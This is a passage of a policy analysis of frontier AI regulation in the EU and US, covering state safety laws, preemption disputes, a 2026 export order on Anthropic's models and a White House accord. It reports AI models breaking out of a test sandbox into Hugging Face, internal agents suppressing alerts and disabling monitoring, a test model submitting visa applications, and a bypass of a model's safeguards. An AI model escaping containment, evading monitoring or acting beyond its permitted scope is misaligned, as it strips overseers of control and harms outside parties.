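
Defenders can reply that the Code improves on the promises companies made in Seoul. A company must now give a regulator its full framework, with measurable tiers, and the Commission can question the company if a later model crosses a tier without the promised safeguards. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

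The events of July 2026 support the critics. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, and the duties had applied to new models for almost a year. Under the Code, companies are supposed to keep models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments, to reduce the risk that the models copy out their own weights. OpenAI had a sandbox and thought it was secure. An inspector reading the company's paperwork would probably have thought so too, and would have had to attack the sandbox to find out otherwise.

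## US state laws and the dispute over preemption

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the American rules most like Europe's come from the states. California's law has applied since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. All three are much milder than the earlier bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. President Trump and much of the technology industry still want federal law to override them, which is called preemption.

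### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut down every copy under its control. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

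The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury or property damage, or threatened public safety. The penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used for training, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a $140 million training run, the maximum would have been $14 million for a first violation and $42 million for a later one.

The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi. Opponents feared that developers would stop publishing model weights if they could be liable for what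 other people did with them. OpenAI also argued that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He was right that size is a poor measure of danger, but extending the duties to small models would have burdened far more companies and drawn stronger objections from the bill's opponents. Two years later, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

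### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom also asked a group of experts, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, to study how the state should regulate AI. In June 2025 the group published a report recommending transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

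SB 53 keeps the 10^26 threshold, the written safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It has no shutdown requirement, no mandatory audits and no ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, calls it a "weaker sequel".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies above the compute threshold that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must publish a plan covering ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it handles the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The state does not set a standard for any of these subjects, but the company must follow its plan and may not make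 misleading statements about it.

The leading developers had already promised in Seoul to publish such plans, so the main change under SB 53 is that the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its plan. A company can still weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The EU's act allows fines of up to 3 per cent. Smaller developers above the compute threshold also have some duties, but they do not appear in the penalty clause.

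Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. After Trump repealed Biden's order, no American government had a right to such information until this law. This requirement may be the law's most useful provision, because the July break-in happened during testing and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. California's definition of risk explicitly includes a model's development and storage, so companies cannot argue, as they might in Europe, that everything before release is exempt.

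SB 53 also closes one of the gaps in Biden's order. A developer that modifies an existing model must add the original training compute to its own, so it cannot stay below the threshold by building on someone else's large model. Distillation remains a way around the rule because it produces a new model instead of modifying the old one.

Newsom's objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53. The legislature acknowledged in the act that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that California may then need another law.

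### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
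- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition covers both misuse and loss of control. It excludes lawful federal government activity, and therefore most military uses. It also seems to exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal closely supervises the model, however much damage they do.

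Developers have to report a narrower set of events called "critical safety incidents". Three of the four kinds require actual harm: a death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, a death or injury after loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

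The Hugging Face break-in probably fits none of the first three, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage near $1 billion. It fits the fourth only if the models also deceived OpenAI when they broke out of their test environment. A later case seems closer to the fourth, because OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The EU's Code, by comparison, requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

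### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that could create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

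The amendment, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole text with one close to SB 53. The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of what the original bill allowed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Unlike SB 53, it also created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. Large developers must fund this office and file a statement with it naming their main owners. A company that operates a frontier model in the state without filing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a business of this size. The power to write rules could matter more, because the office can respond to a new danger without waiting for the legislature.

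Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The table's incident deadline and penalties for Illinois come from the engrossed bill, the version before final passage.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
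|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | more than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | same, for models developed or used in New York; universities exempt | same thresholds as California |
| Published safety plan | yes | yes | yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
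| Compulsory outside audit | no | no | every year |
| Whistleblower protection | yes, for safety staff | no | yes, for safety staff |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; plans and audits a year later |

California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, and a large company must also give them an anonymous way to report internally. Employees in other roles have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

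### Who checks the developers

Under the Illinois bill, a large developer chooses and pays its own auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

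The audit under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers compliance with the law, including whether the company follows its own safety plan. The auditor does not have to decide whether the plan is good enough or the model is safe, so a company with a weak plan could pass by following it. But because the auditor must examine internal controls, the audit may reveal that a company has ignored its own safeguards. Officials could not easily discover this from the company's published documents.

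California passed two laws on outside checks of AI in September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme, run by the state's Government Operations Agency, for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described these organizations as "super-auditors" that could judge whether a model goes beyond the legal minimum. That assessment is closer to a judgement on safety than the Illinois audit is. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

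SB 813 is voluntary, so it will have little effect on a company that doesn't want to be examined, unless customers or insurers start to demand an examination. The registry may be useful sooner, since few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer and Illinois will need such auditors from 2028.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco. He alleges that it knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes his claim that this was "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major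 AI laboratory has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta reportedly sued under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than frontier AI. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentions SB 53 in its account of the complaint. The older laws offer him much broader remedies. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), whereas violating SB 53's duties on developers carries only a civil penalty. SB 53 expressly preserves companies' duties under other laws, so he did not have to choose between it and the older laws.

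No penalty under SB 53 has become public, and New York and Illinois cannot enforce their laws yet. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Californian companies are complying, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services has to produce its first anonymised summary in January 2027. Before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself, but a company that kept quiet about a similar incident might never face a lawsuit.

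Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa's attorney general leads a group from 15 states that is also seeking information about the break-in. The group includes Texas and Utah, so Republican as well as Democratic states are interested in the case.

### Attempts to override the states

A federal statute can override state law on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace those laws. State lawmakers, attorneys general and consumer groups objected, as did some Republicans in Congress, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

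Trump then tried to act without Congress. In November 2025 he demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, and on 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365. An earlier draft of the order had singled out SB 53, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. The signed order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme.

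The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to abolish state laws. This is true of the order itself, which instructs federal officials and does not bind state legislatures. The task force must still persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI both sued over a Colorado law on AI, but the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The administration has also acted through the Federal Trade Commission, which in July sought comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as overridden wherever they conflict with federal regulation.

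Political pressure has worked faster than litigation. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill similar to SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it included federal duties, such as risk plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but it would have frozen state laws on the same subjects for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judges that its preemption clause would make it harmful overall.

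Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Those requirements are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws, so a suit like Bonta's might survive.

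On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding only state laws that protect the public less. Lau and colleagues report that the redraft would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan has not released the full text.

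### One standard or several

The strongest argument for a national standard is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. A model trained in California can help an attacker in Ohio, and federal agencies have intelligence about foreign threats that no state can match. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). State action also raises a democratic objection because developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so California's rules affect people who cannot vote there.

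Industry stresses the cost of conflicting state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says conflicting definitions and duties weigh most on small businesses. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue that it expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

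The cost argument is weak for the frontier laws. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by CCIA's count, but very few concern frontier models, and the main duties in those few do not apply to small businesses. The three frontier laws also share most of their wording. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they have already created a national standard in practice. A company can write one safety plan for all three states and meet the 72-hour deadline everywhere. California and Illinois also provide for accepting compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules, although Illinois would also require those rules to mandate audits.

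Supporters of state action reply that Congress has had years to act and has passed nothing. States can also try different approaches, such as the Illinois audit, and Congress can copy what works. Fiefia opposes a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". In June he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use such a clause to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In September, however, Bonta and attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate the largest developers.

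Federal rules would address catastrophic risk better than state laws if they were at least as strict as the best of those laws. Until Congress passes such rules, overriding the states would remove the only binding safety duties most American developers have under US law. Trahan's minimum standard avoids that danger, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they want. It could also lead to disputes over which laws are "more protective". For example, a state might set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents but define incidents more narrowly, and a judge would have to decide whether federal law preempts the state's.

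Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so Trahan may be able to get her version through the House without Obernolte. In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, she would have to win over at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto the bill.

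## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models and the voluntary accord

Without a federal safety law, the Trump administration has dealt with dangerous models through export controls and voluntary agreements. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter ordering it to stop giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic shut both down worldwide that night, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. In September President Trump and six technology companies signed a safety accord that has no legal force.

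### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order promising voluntary cooperation with AI developers. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The earlier version would have given the government 90 days to review a model before release. The final order cut this to 30, as the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains.

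The part of the order on new models is mainly about hacking. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer:

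- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it
- help the government choose those partners

The partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before criminals got the same help. This plan is sensible, and testing a model's hacking ability is a better guide to this danger than measuring its training compute, as Biden's order did. But Trump's order provides no test for biological weapons or loss of control, which Biden's reporting duty covered. The threshold is also secret, so developers cannot check their own models against it.

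Trump also specified that this section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), repeats that promise. However, the clause limits only that section, not the licensing powers that Congress gave the executive branch in 2018, which the Commerce Department soon used against Anthropic.

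### The letter and its withdrawal

Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

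Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it cut off both.

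Company engineers and officials then negotiated almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were a small, government-approved group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Mythos 5, the less restricted of the two models, therefore came back first.

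Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day. By then it had added safeguards against the weakness that had worried officials. According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on standards and release procedures for these and future models
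- tell the government about any malicious activity

Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The promises are too vague for an outsider to judge whether the company is keeping them.

### Whether the order was proportionate

Lutnick gave a legal reason for the order but little evidence. He wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic complained that he had provided no details, and Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the letter, found no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

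The discovery of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards reportedly prompted the order. An American company had told senior officials that researchers had found the bypass, according to Mayer Brown lawyers writing on Mondaq. The lawyers cite public reports that it gave users the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attack code.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It added that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly.

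Neither side published enough for outsiders to settle this. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a good answer if the bypass could do no more than the demonstration showed. But a skilled attacker might have done more with the method, and Anthropic itself expected someone to find a broad bypass eventually.

The company was more convincing about the standard the government had applied. No developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so if officials recalled every model with a narrow gap, they would stop nearly every new release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, took Anthropic's side in an open letter on 14 June. Many of them use such models to find flaws in their own systems, so they have an interest in access but are also good judges of what the models add. The government could have asked Anthropic to close the gap before cutting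 anyone off, which is roughly how the dispute ended.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 export control act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get an item.

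Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for that fear. But they found no precedent for requiring a licence on that basis for every foreigner in the world, whatever their nationality or occupation.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A customer abroad types a request and receives an answer, while the model stays on machines that Anthropic controls. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over a network is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to regulate remote use.

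It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology". The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name the item. The best defence of the order is that a model can produce such information. If it writes working attack code for a foreign user, the government might have the power to control that answer. That would justify restricting certain answers, but most of Fable 5's users were not asking for attack code.

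The Biden administration's abandoned 2025 control on model weights had a stronger legal basis, because weights are a file that someone can send abroad. A government has to stop weights before they leave, because nobody can retrieve them afterward. With remote access, the developer can watch for misuse and cut a user off later. This ability made the June order effective at once, but it also made a complete shutdown harder to justify.

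Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Because Lutnick withdrew the order so soon, a court may never rule on whether it was legal.

### Users in allied countries

Businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and, Woodward and Rogoyski note, had no contractual remedy. Even Britain, whose institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, got no exception.

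The immediate damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Woodward and Rogoyski also acknowledge that basic security failings, such as unpatched systems, still account for most successful intrusions. They worry more that countries will come to rely on frontier models to defend hospitals or power grids, and that Washington could then withdraw the models overnight.

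They recommend that smaller countries negotiate guaranteed access, run more AI on infrastructure they control, and keep models with published weights as a backup. This backup is politically awkward because many of the strongest such models are Chinese. Two weeks after Anthropic restored access, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which the US government could not switch off. The order was meant to keep American technology from China's military, but it may have given American allies a reason to use Chinese models.

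### OpenAI's limited release

The administration handled OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, differently. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release it only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

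OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but Anthropic had just lost two models, so OpenAI could hardly treat the request as optional. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had no objection to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

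The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The delay was short, and OpenAI's process was much less disruptive than Anthropic's because nobody lost a model they were already using. But officials still chose who could have the model, and they published no rules for making that choice.

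### Speed without rules

The Commerce Department got Fable 5 off the market within hours of sending its letter. In December, the European Commission, which can also order a model off the market, was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. If foreign spies had been using Fable 5 to write attack code, months of questions would have been far too slow.

To act that quickly, the government gave up almost everything that would let others check its decision. Commerce did not publish its criteria for judging a model too dangerous for foreigners, so other developers could not tell whether their models might be restricted next. Anthropic had no chance to answer the evidence before the order took effect, and officials had no deadline for reviewing it. The 2018 act also leaves few grounds for challenging such decisions in court. Given the earlier quarrel over military uses, outsiders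 cannot rule out that officials treated Anthropic more harshly than they would have treated a friendlier company.

A law could keep the speed and add the missing protections. For example, it might let officials suspend a model at once but require them to publish their reasons and persuade a judge within two weeks. Anthropic wants a statute that lets the government block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest a smaller change that needs no new law. BIS would publish a temporary export classification that sets the same technical limits for every developer.

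Better procedure would still not extend an export control to accidents at home, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which involved no foreign customer.

### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June could have provided published criteria. On 4 August, officials presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others, who agreed to it. The administration then declined to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

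She reports that the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but someone familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review, during which it stays in a high-security environment and even the company's own employees have limited access. Limiting employees' access could reduce the danger from models that companies use internally before release, but only for a month at the end of development.

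The framework appears not to cover models with published weights, even though no government can recall them. A voluntary American scheme could not have bound Alibaba or Moonshot, but it could have covered American companies that publish weights. Some of those companies fear that customers will now prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

The secrecy drew complaints from people who otherwise disagree. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime", while Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work in a way the public can question. Advocacy groups argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed to see the framework while drafting its own rules. Officials have a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because publishing them could help attackers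 and let developers train models to pass. That reason doesn't explain why officials also withheld the definitions and the review procedure.

### The White House accord

By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Trump responded on 29 September with the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the administration's new term for AI. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

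The companies promised four layers of control. On 3 December they met officials and agreed on dates for these controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Layer | Its task | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | monitor models' abilities and behaviour, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
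| Internal team | check that the controls work and fix problems | in place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | assess the controls independently | hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord applies during training as well as after release, so it covers the stage at which the Hugging Face break-in happened. This is its main advantage over an export order or a review just before launch. But nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text only raises the possibility of making the commitments law later.

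The outside audit is the most valuable promise, but each company chooses its own auditor, so it could hire a lenient one and still claim to have kept its word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories also did not adopt a common method of testing. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly to stop careless audit firms from undercutting careful ones. The Illinois law has some rules of this kind, including a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result.

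### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period to decide how the government should handle the technology.

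At that first meeting, the group commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". These subjects cover biological misuse and loss of control, which the June order's test had left out. The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, bypassed safeguards and similar problems. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but have not created a legal duty to report or a penalty for failing to do so.

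Other agencies can use existing law. Andrew Ferguson, another vice chair, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts expects the commission to compel testimony from executives and demand documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). If a company announces that it follows the accord and then ignores it, the commission could treat the claim as deception, which would give the accord some indirect legal force.

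The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force will mainly target foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who misuse AI. It will also write guidance for prosecutors on evaluating companies' compliance measures. The Super Intelligence Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

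## How political attention became measures

Attention to AI has led to binding rules most easily when officials already had the legal power to act and the rule served an existing government goal. This helps explain why the United States restricted chips in 2022 and why Congress has still not passed a safety law after a summer in which AI models broke into other companies' systems.

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon argued that governments take up a subject when people see a problem, someone has a solution ready and the political mood is favourable. A disaster or scandal can briefly bring these together, opening what he called a policy window. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applies this theory to US AI policy, which suggests three explanations to test: expert groups with ready proposals, shocks that open a window, and fit with an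 existing goal such as rivalry with China.

| Measure | Trigger | Main sponsor | Stated reason | Legal authority | Time from trigger to effect | Binding | Fate by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | security commission's report, March 2021 | White House, BIS | China's military and surveillance | 2018 export control act | 19 months | yes | in force, looser for the H200 |
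| British testing institute | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Rishi Sunak | severe risks from frontier models | none | 11 months | no | continues under a new name |
| Biden's executive order | ChatGPT | White House | weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Defense Production Act | 11 months | yes, for reporting | repealed January 2025 |
| EU duties on models | ChatGPT | European Parliament | systemic risk | AI Act | 32 months, 44 to enforcement | yes | in force |
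| Worldwide chip licensing | growth of data centres abroad | White House, BIS | misuse of powerful AI | 2018 export control act | never enforced | yes | repealed November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Scott Wiener | catastrophic risk | new state law | 15 months | yes | in force |
| Export order on Anthropic | bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Howard Lutnick | foreign military intelligence | 2018 export control act | about 3 days | yes | withdrawn after 18 days |
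| White House accord | break-ins disclosed in July 2026 | President Trump | control of advanced models | none | about 10 weeks | no | first deadlines due |
| Limits on rented chips | warnings since 2022, Nvidia scandal of October 2026 | Treasury, National Security Council | Chinese access to chips | 2018 export control act, partly disputed | 4 years, or 3 weeks from the scandal | yes | in force |
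| Three chip bills | sales and smuggling to China, then the Nvidia scandal | Jim Banks, Brian Mast and others | China's military, diversion of chips | new federal law | pending | would be | awaiting votes |

Choosing the triggers takes some judgement. For example, European governments were already discussing general-purpose models before ChatGPT, and officials are unlikely to have written the rule on rented chips from scratch in the three weeks after the scandal broke.

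How fast governments acted depended on whether an official already had the legal power to act, not on the size of the shock. Lutnick had a statute he could use, so he stopped two models within days over a flaw whose seriousness is still in dispute. No federal official had a similar power over tests inside the United States, so the July break-ins led to a one-page accord. But rules that officials make alone are easy to undo. Biden's order, the worldwide licensing rule and the order on Anthropic are all gone, while the European and Californian laws remain.

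### Experts with proposals ready

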